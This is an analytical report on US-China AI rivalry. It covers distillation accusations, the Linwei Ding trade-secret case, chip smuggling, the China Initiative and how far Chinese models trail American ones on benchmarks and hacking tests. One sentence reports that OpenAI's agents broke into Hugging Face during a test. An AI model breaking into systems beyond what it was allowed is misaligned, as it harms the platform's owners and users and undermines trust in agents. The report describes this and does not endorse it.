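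None of this makes the accusations Sinophobic. The terms of service also apply to American competitors, and Anthropic named particular companies and explained what it thought each had done. Its case is weaker where it links those companies to the Chinese state. Anthropic argued that distilled models probably lack safeguards against misuse, and that foreign labs can feed them into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It mentioned labs "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party" without saying which labs it meant or how the control works. SCSP distinguished more carefully between companies, finding documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only indirect ties between the state and Moonshot or MiniMax.

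Anthropic also had its own reason to stress distillation. It supports export controls, and the rapid progress of Chinese labs can be used to argue that the controls don't work. In its February post, Anthropic rejected this argument, saying that the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, the controls have been more effective than they look. But Anthropic gave no measurement of how much of the progress depended on those capabilities, and its counts of exchanges don't show this.

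In the September advisory, the agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to find out. If companies treated a connection to China as grounds for suspicion, these mistakes would mostly affect Chinese users.

### American products built on Chinese models

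While American officials accuse Chinese labs of copying, many American companies use those labs' models. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers had launched a series of products built on Chinese open models. China's commerce ministry cited an appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups to their government not to cut off their access to such models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to Z.AI's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack.

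Usage figures give some support to the same conclusion. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. In the first week of September, Chinese models were used more there than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row, and four of the five most popular models were Chinese. OpenRouter has customers in many countries, though, and its data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

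Building a product on an open-weight model is different from covert distillation, because the maker has published the weights for others to use. American demand for Chinese models is poor evidence that the models are original, since a cheap copy can be popular too. Johnson attributes their appeal to "good-enough performance" at little or no cost. The demand does show that sanctions on these models would also hurt American companies. A start-up that had built its product on Kimi K3, for example, would lose its supplier whether or not Moonshot had trained on Claude.

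## Espionage, chip smuggling and the China Initiative

A customer with enough accounts can distil a model from outside. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents copy an American model's weights with an insider's help. Such a theft would be more serious than distillation because it would give the thieves the model itself. No Chinese theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. The closest case on record is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied the designs of the company's AI supercomputers while he was starting a business in China.

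### The Google engineer

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began copying confidential documents, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He pasted the text into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of them were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). These covered Google's own AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include a model's weights.

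About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not tell Google about either. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He also sent colleagues a document containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", which referred to Google's computing platform. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he would seem to be at work.

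In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI official, said in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

That went further than the charge of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled, when Ding tried to get the case dismissed, that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore relied on Ding's business plans. Late in 2023 he had applied to a state talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level, and according to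 an internal memo, Zhisuan hoped to serve government agencies and universities.

The thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding planned to work with the Chinese state dated from that autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company.

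On 20 August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He called Ding's trial "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime (Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). He then sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals.

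The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China. The espionage charges didn't require that, but prosecutors also failed to prove a weaker claim that was necessary for conviction. Beijing could still have gained from the theft, because a copy of Google's supercomputer would have been useful to state customers, and Ding had planned to sell to them. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and no public evidence shows that they reached a Chinese AI lab.

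In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the start-up programme that had invested in it) and three related companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That may be mostly right about Chinese AI in general, but it doesn't address the seven theft convictions.

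### Other thefts, and those nobody hears about

China spies on the United States, and American courts have convicted people for it. A federal judge sentenced Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor, to 200 months in prison after a jury convicted him of espionage. Prosecutors had accused him of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*. In an earlier case, the Justice Department announced that a Chinese citizen named Zhang had been sentenced for economic espionage after stealing secrets from two American chip companies, Avago and Skyworks. But in July 2026 prosecutors dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

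The recent cases closest to AI involve several countries. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three Iranian engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other companies and sending them to Iran (AFP's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran* (2026)), though the Google secrets concerned a phone processor (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026)). A former OpenAI engineer is in custody, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors cited his ties to Saudi Arabia when arguing to detain him, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Associated Press' *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026) reports charges against a man whom Russia allegedly recruited to gather intelligence on the staff of a Silicon Valley defence company. In August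 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking its secrets to a new job at OpenAI.

These cases surely undercount theft. Google has a system that logs suspicious transfers, but the company took 19 months to discover Ding's main uploads. In early December 2023 it noticed a later batch, but Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the rest only after it learned of his pitch in Beijing, a public talk that a more careful thief might not have given.

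Companies may also keep quiet about breaches they discover. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual. Governments also have reason to keep cases secret, because a trial can expose how they caught a spy. In other cases they can't make an arrest because the hacker stays in China.

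The lack of a known theft of model weights is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, though it doesn't suggest that one has. A forecaster who predicts such a theft can reasonably argue from China's wider espionage and the growing value of the weights, but has no known precedent to cite.

Later accounts tend to make the record look more conclusive than it is. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (November 2026), an article on China's "total mobilization" for technology theft, listed Ding's arrest among its examples without mentioning that a judge had since acquitted him of espionage. It also reported an FBI estimate that Chinese government-backed hackers outnumber the whole American cybersecurity workforce by 50 to 1. Christopher Wray, when he was FBI director, had compared them only with the FBI's own cyber staff.

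### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is a different offence from espionage. A smuggler buys chips that Nvidia sells openly to approved customers and sends them where American export controls forbid. The recipient gains computing power but no secrets about how to build a model, and may be a company with no ties to an intelligence service.

The chip-smuggling cases involve much larger sums than the Ding case. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Texas company, pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A month later prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals over a smaller scheme that had sent about 400 older A100 chips to China.

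The biggest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and a third man with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors said the Southeast Asian company's purchases totalled about $2.5 billion, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. On 8 December 2026 they added another defendant, Shuwei Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and its customers. The charges remain unproven. The Next Web reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in their own smuggling investigation.

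These amounts allow a rough check on *AI 2027*, which has smugglers bring the equivalent of 450,000 H100s into China in a year. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, Hsu's $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, and the full $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000. But prosecutors catch only some smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The forecast was high but not absurd, and chip smuggling, unlike the theft of model weights, was already happening.

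DeepSeek is the lab most often named in such accusations. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export controls, and that it had access to large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek also says it trained V3 on H800s, and the arithmetic supports this, but its account can't show what other chips the company owns.

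A later allegation concerns Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips that smugglers had first installed in data centres outside China. After inspectors approved the sites, the smugglers allegedly took the servers apart and shipped them in pieces. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and called the idea "farfetched", but promised to pursue any tip. The Korea Daily describes a more recent report in which an American non-profit group claims to have digital forensic evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips. DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly answered the Blackwell allegation.

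Nobody in this dispute is neutral. Nvidia wants to sell to China and would be embarrassed by large-scale smuggling, while officials who support the controls can use it to explain why Chinese models keep improving. If the Blackwell allegation is true, DeepSeek broke American rules to obtain better chips, but its published methods would still be its own work.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, which made trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage for China's benefit a Justice Department priority. One of its goals was to pursue "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers in laboratories and universities whom China had drawn into transferring technology.

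In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors charged them with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funding agencies. Most were not accused of passing on secrets. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 of the department's cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted.

Neither figure proves bias on its own. A programme that looks for people with ties to China will mostly find people of Chinese heritage, and some defendants were in China and never came to trial. Prosecutors also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his Chinese funding. A comparison between groups is more informative. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018) made one for an earlier period, using a sample of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. Prosecutors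 never proved espionage or another serious crime against about one in five of the Asian defendants, roughly twice the rate for everyone else. This suggests they brought weaker cases against Asian defendants, though the sample was small.

The prosecution of Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was one of two that did the most to discredit the initiative. Hu stood trial on charges of hiding a connection with a Beijing university from NASA, which had funded his work. An FBI agent admitted at the trial that he had used false information to justify putting Hu under surveillance. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on all charges without a second trial. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the ruling.

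In January 2021, FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on charges of concealing Chinese affiliations in a grant application to the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, before it went to trial. Department officials had said that he was not required to disclose those affiliations.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

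That perception was widespread. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the initiative's last months. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though that does not mean they would leave. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

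The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to create a similar programme, the CCP Initiative, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The Justice Department does not appear to have restored the old programme since then. It still prosecutes individuals, as it did Ding, and the announcement of his conviction credits the FBI and the National Security Division but does not mention a special initiative.

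### Chinese researchers in American AI

A return to such suspicion would affect a large part of the American AI workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Companies mostly keep their staff lists private, but when Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named had been born in China, according to the New York Times.

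Most such researchers have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019, and found 87 of them still at American institutions in 2025. The figure covers only people with established careers, so it doesn't measure how many students decided not to come, and it can't be used to predict what will happen if security rules tighten. Yao, who left Anthropic partly over its language about China, would count as having stayed, because he went to Google DeepMind.

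### What the cases say about suspicion by origin

Public prosecutions in 2025 and 2026 produced one conviction for stealing AI secrets to build a business in China, and no conviction for stealing them for the Chinese state that still stands. If, for illustration, American AI employs 5,000 people from China, one thief is 0.02% of them. *AI 2027* put "several" Chinese spies among the 250 people with access to OpenBrain's secrets, or more than 1%. The comparison isn't exact, since most spies go undetected and an intelligence service would concentrate on the people with the best access. But the gap is so wide that the scenario's figure must come from reasoning about what China would want to do rather than from known cases.

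One serious argument for paying attention to origin is that Chinese intelligence officers use it to choose whom to approach. The Korea Daily describes a Chinese immigrant in Oregon whom an operative recruited for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. His wife later photographed a list of Chinese American navy recruits to find more candidates. After their arrest, the man and the operative said they had not been free to refuse the ministry. A researcher with parents in China can face pressure that most of their colleagues can't, and an employer who ignored this would also be failing to protect that researcher.

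Even so, excluding people by national origin is a poor way to stop spying. Suppose that 380 of a company's 1,000 researchers come from China and that two of them are spies. Excluding everyone from China would remove both spies and 378 innocent people. The company would lose more than a third of its researchers, and China could still try to recruit from the rest. It recruited Korbein Schultz, an American soldier, who sold military documents to a contact in China and received a seven-year sentence in 2025. Thieves may also sell to countries other than their own. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight hacking tools from an American defence contractor and passed them to a Russian broker, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

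Suspicion can also narrow the explanations people consider. The Korea Daily, citing CNN, reports that American intelligence agencies disagree about a Chinese woman whose ties to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, caused a scandal. It gives two possibilities, that she was an intelligence officer or that the state had co-opted her as a private citizen. It does not mention the possibility that she was not working for the state.

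Ding's conduct would have been a much better warning than his nationality. He copied more than a thousand documents that he had no reason to keep, took on a second job and had someone else scan his badge. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors maintained that Google had restricted the most sensitive ones, and the jury accepted that they were trade secrets. Tighter access controls and closer monitoring of bulk copying would have hindered Ding and would hinder a thief from any country.

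Wrongly accusing scientists can also help China. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

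## How far behind Chinese models are, forecast and measured

On broad collections of standard tests, the best Chinese models at the end of 2026 are about three or four months behind the best American ones. They have usually been further behind on hacking tasks and on tests whose questions developers can't see in advance. China's shortage of computing power is far greater than one would expect from these gaps.

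### Subtracting one date from another

Researchers can measure a capability gap by counting the days between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model first matching it. Anyone can do this with the dates and scores that the research group Epoch AI publishes for its Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, on 7 August 2025. The first Chinese model in Epoch AI's table to reach that score was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The gap was 256 days, or more than eight months.

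The same table gives a much shorter gap if the researcher looks back from the Chinese model. The first American model to score at least 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days before Kimi K2.6. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the best American score had jumped from about 150 to 153.5 in one step, and Kimi K2.6 scored in between. Looking back from a Chinese release ignores the time that Chinese labs spent just below the earlier American score. Two weeks before Kimi K2.6, for example, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 had missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points.

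Researchers can also convert the gap in points into time. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led the public American models with 157.7, about 6 points ahead of Kimi. At 14 points a year, that lead equals a little over five months of progress.

All these results are less precise than they look. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of this range would put the model below GPT-5, and a score at the top would put it above GPT-5.4 Pro.

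### The latest results

On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models, measured the lag of open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first public American model to reach that level, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, and the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

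The lag grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Any lag measured this way rises by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something new. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and about 5 points behind on Epoch's index. By late October it was at least 8 points behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166 and ranked two other American models higher. The lag also depends on the starting date. Customers could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and counting from then would reduce its initial lag to less than two months.

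China is ahead in open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 1 December, so Raschka puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* lists models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.AI as the four most capable with open weights.

These comparisons leave out Alibaba's newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba did not release its weights. Bloomberg reported that the company launched it in mid-November and claimed it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If outside tests support that claim, the gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between open and closed models.

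Epoch AI's averages are somewhat longer than Raschka's latest figure. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the leading open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. For Chinese models, it found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In an earlier comparison, Epoch put the average lag of open-weight models at three months. One likely reason for the difference is that the open-weight figure includes American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was only 71 days behind in Raschka's data.

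Another way to compare models is by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and has a reason to favour a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

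Some summaries make the gap sound smaller than these estimates do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. That figure is a difference in scores, not time, and when the best models all do well on a test, months of progress may add only a few points.

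### Why DeepSeek V4 is two months behind or eight

Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, disagree more than most. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The blogger yaroslavvb estimated a similar lag of 2.2 months in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis.

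CAISI treated the models like students taking an exam. It gave each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and chose the values that best fitted the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its formula was:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. CAISI reported ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1260. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4, so its odds of success are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

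V4's results varied greatly from test to test. It scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, slightly better than Opus 4.6 on each. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs from one programming language into another, V4 scored 44%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

One explanation is that V4's training data included questions from the public tests, or that DeepSeek tuned the model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a similar pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI also tested, had almost the same profile as V4, scoring 90% or more on the mathematics contests and only 41% on PortBench. A model from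 any country can evidently do well on familiar kinds of test and poorly on unfamiliar ones.

CAISI's choices also affect the result. It weighted five subjects equally, so hacking, on which V4 did badly, counts for a fifth of the total even though few customers need it. CAISI also belongs to a government that accuses DeepSeek of copying. But it committed to its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its eight-month estimate is credible for harder and less familiar work, and the two-month figures are more relevant to the kinds of tasks in public benchmarks.

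Developers everywhere choose which results to publish, and they sometimes include unflattering ones. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, so Moonshot included tests that its model lost.

The measured gap for a single model can also depend on the kind of test. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on the AIME 34 days after o1's full release. On the broader Progress Index it was 130 days behind, because it reached only a level that American models had passed the previous September. No fixed set of tests solves this problem, since old tests become too easy and new ones measure different skills. For its history of open models, SemiAnalysis therefore divided the years since 2022 into eras and used the benchmarks that mattered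 in each.

Unreleased models also make the gap harder to measure. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds nearly four months to the lag of a Chinese model that matched it. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. This could be true of Chinese labs too, but outsiders can't date models they don't know about.

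### Hacking tests

Governments pay particular attention to hacking, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its safeguards. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes judged Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at hacking. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

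Other Chinese models did better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and put it four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, using a hacking version of Epoch's index.

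Anthropic researchers also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was also arguing that its own safeguards were much better. But its estimate of the gap is slightly shorter than Epoch's, so it did not understate what the Chinese model could do.

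The most recent result is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which compared the two models on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October. The institute concluded that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" since July.

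### What people predicted

In 2025 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, collected old predictions about China in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* The user complained that few people had admitted their mistakes. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns against the race to build AGI, had said about two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A user called Eva_B had written that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete with the United States to develop AGI.

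Leahy replied that when he said this, only American companies had been stoking the race. He compared the complaint to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession, and added that his recent interviews reflected how things had changed. This is a reasonable description of 2023, but a statement about risk is also about the future. A better defence came from a user called garrison, who objected to being on the list. He had said only that a 793-page report to Congress contained no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, not that China wasn't doing so. He also noted that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were impressive progress but did not extend the limit of what AI could do.

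Another participant blamed the underestimates on a lack of Chinese AI research until a few years earlier. Anyone could have checked this by counting conference papers. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) ranks institutions by the number of papers NeurIPS accepted from them between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University came first, with 643, and Peking University second, with 458. Publishing many papers doesn't guarantee a frontier model, but it should have made people hesitate to dismiss China.

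The user who had compiled the predictions then made the opposite mistake, writing that China had obviously caught up. Some experts made the same mistake. Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, forecast that China would probably match American models during 2025 (Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*). Recorded Future, an American intelligence company, was more cautious. In May 2025 it used Elo scores, which rank models by direct comparisons, to estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and it thought the gap was shrinking.

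The table compares these predictions with later measurements. It also includes the six-month gap that *AI 2027* gave its fictional Chinese lab and the "several months" in Anthropic's policy paper *2028*.

| Source and date | Prediction or estimate | What measurements showed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, about 2023 | No appreciable risk from non-Western countries | Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind from 2023 to 2025 | Underestimated China |
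| Eva_B, before 2025 | China lacked the resources to compete | Chinese labs stayed within months despite a shortage of chips | Underestimated China |
| *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, 2025 | China had caught up | Every leading model on Epoch's index was still American | Overestimated China |
| Heim, 2025 | China would probably match American models that year | More than 8 months behind at the end of the year | Overestimated China |
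| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading Chinese lab about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | 3 to 8 months, depending on the test | About right |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | 3 to 6 months behind, and closing | Nearly 5 months at the time, but growing by December | Right about the size, wrong about the short-term trend |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "Several months" behind | 2 to 8 months, depending on the test | Right, but vague |

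The table's figures for 2025 follow from Epoch's scores. When Recorded Future published its estimate on 8 May 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 139, which o1 had passed less than five months earlier, on 17 December 2024. By the end of 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3. The first American model to score higher, o3, had come out on 16 April, more than eight months earlier. CAISI's tests showed the same slowdown in Chinese progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it was released in November, was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 from August.

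The gap then shrank again in 2026. People who extrapolated from DeepSeek's success in January 2025 expected China to catch up too soon, and anyone extrapolating from December 2025 would have expected it to fall further behind. The early dismissals underestimated Chinese models, as critics of American prejudice would expect. But *AI 2027* and Anthropic, both accused of hostility towards China, did not underestimate them.

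### Much further behind in compute

Heim was wrong about the models of 2025, but he explained how a country can nearly match another's models while having far less compute. He estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much AI compute as China. The AI Futures Project estimated five times as much for 2024. Both figures, which are from 2024 and 2025, are estimates because neither country publishes a count of its chips.

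China's own chip production is even further behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's. Heim wrote that replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then its best chip. The larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to run as a single machine.

Huawei did not make all of those chips in China. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of each processor, for a Chinese company that was secretly acting for Huawei. TSMC had failed to check this customer. Heim estimated that the dies had the combined computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s. That is about seven times the middle estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

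A country can produce an excellent model despite all this because training takes only a fraction of the chips that a large AI industry uses. Suppose one country has a million chips, another has 100,000, and a frontier model needs 50,000 of them for three months. Both countries can train it. Meanwhile, the first has 950,000 chips left for experiments, other models and customers, and the second has 50,000. Their best models may be equally good, but the first country has 19 times as much computing power for everything else.

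Heim compares the chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one outstanding product, but it can't make many copies or try out many designs. He also describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips are available to run them. On this view, the American advantage would show up more in how much work AI does across the economy than in the quality of the best model.

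Chinese labs have also needed less compute for a given level of performance. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, or 119 times as many. Yet Grok 4, which came out four months earlier, scored only 2.4 points higher on Epoch's index. Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, but it would have to be far too high to erase the difference. Chinese labs needed less compute partly because followers can learn from published research and need fewer failed experiments, and distillation may also have helped.

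This may not last. If each new generation of models needs a much larger training run, the smaller country in the example will eventually be unable to train one. Heim expected export controls to have more effect for this reason. Private American investment in AI, which Caixin Global puts at $285.9 billion, supports the same conclusion. Caixin Global also counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, a much smaller difference than the one in chips.

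### Who uses Chinese models

Recorded Future thought the spread of AI through the economy would decide who gained most from it, and couldn't tell which country was ahead in adoption. China led in AI patents in many industries, but a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention.

OpenRouter's figures, which measure actual use, showed Chinese models ahead of American ones for months. They are better evidence than download counts, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.

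Price helps to explain the demand. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This advantage is real, but much smaller than people might expect from the famous $5.6 million figure for training V3.

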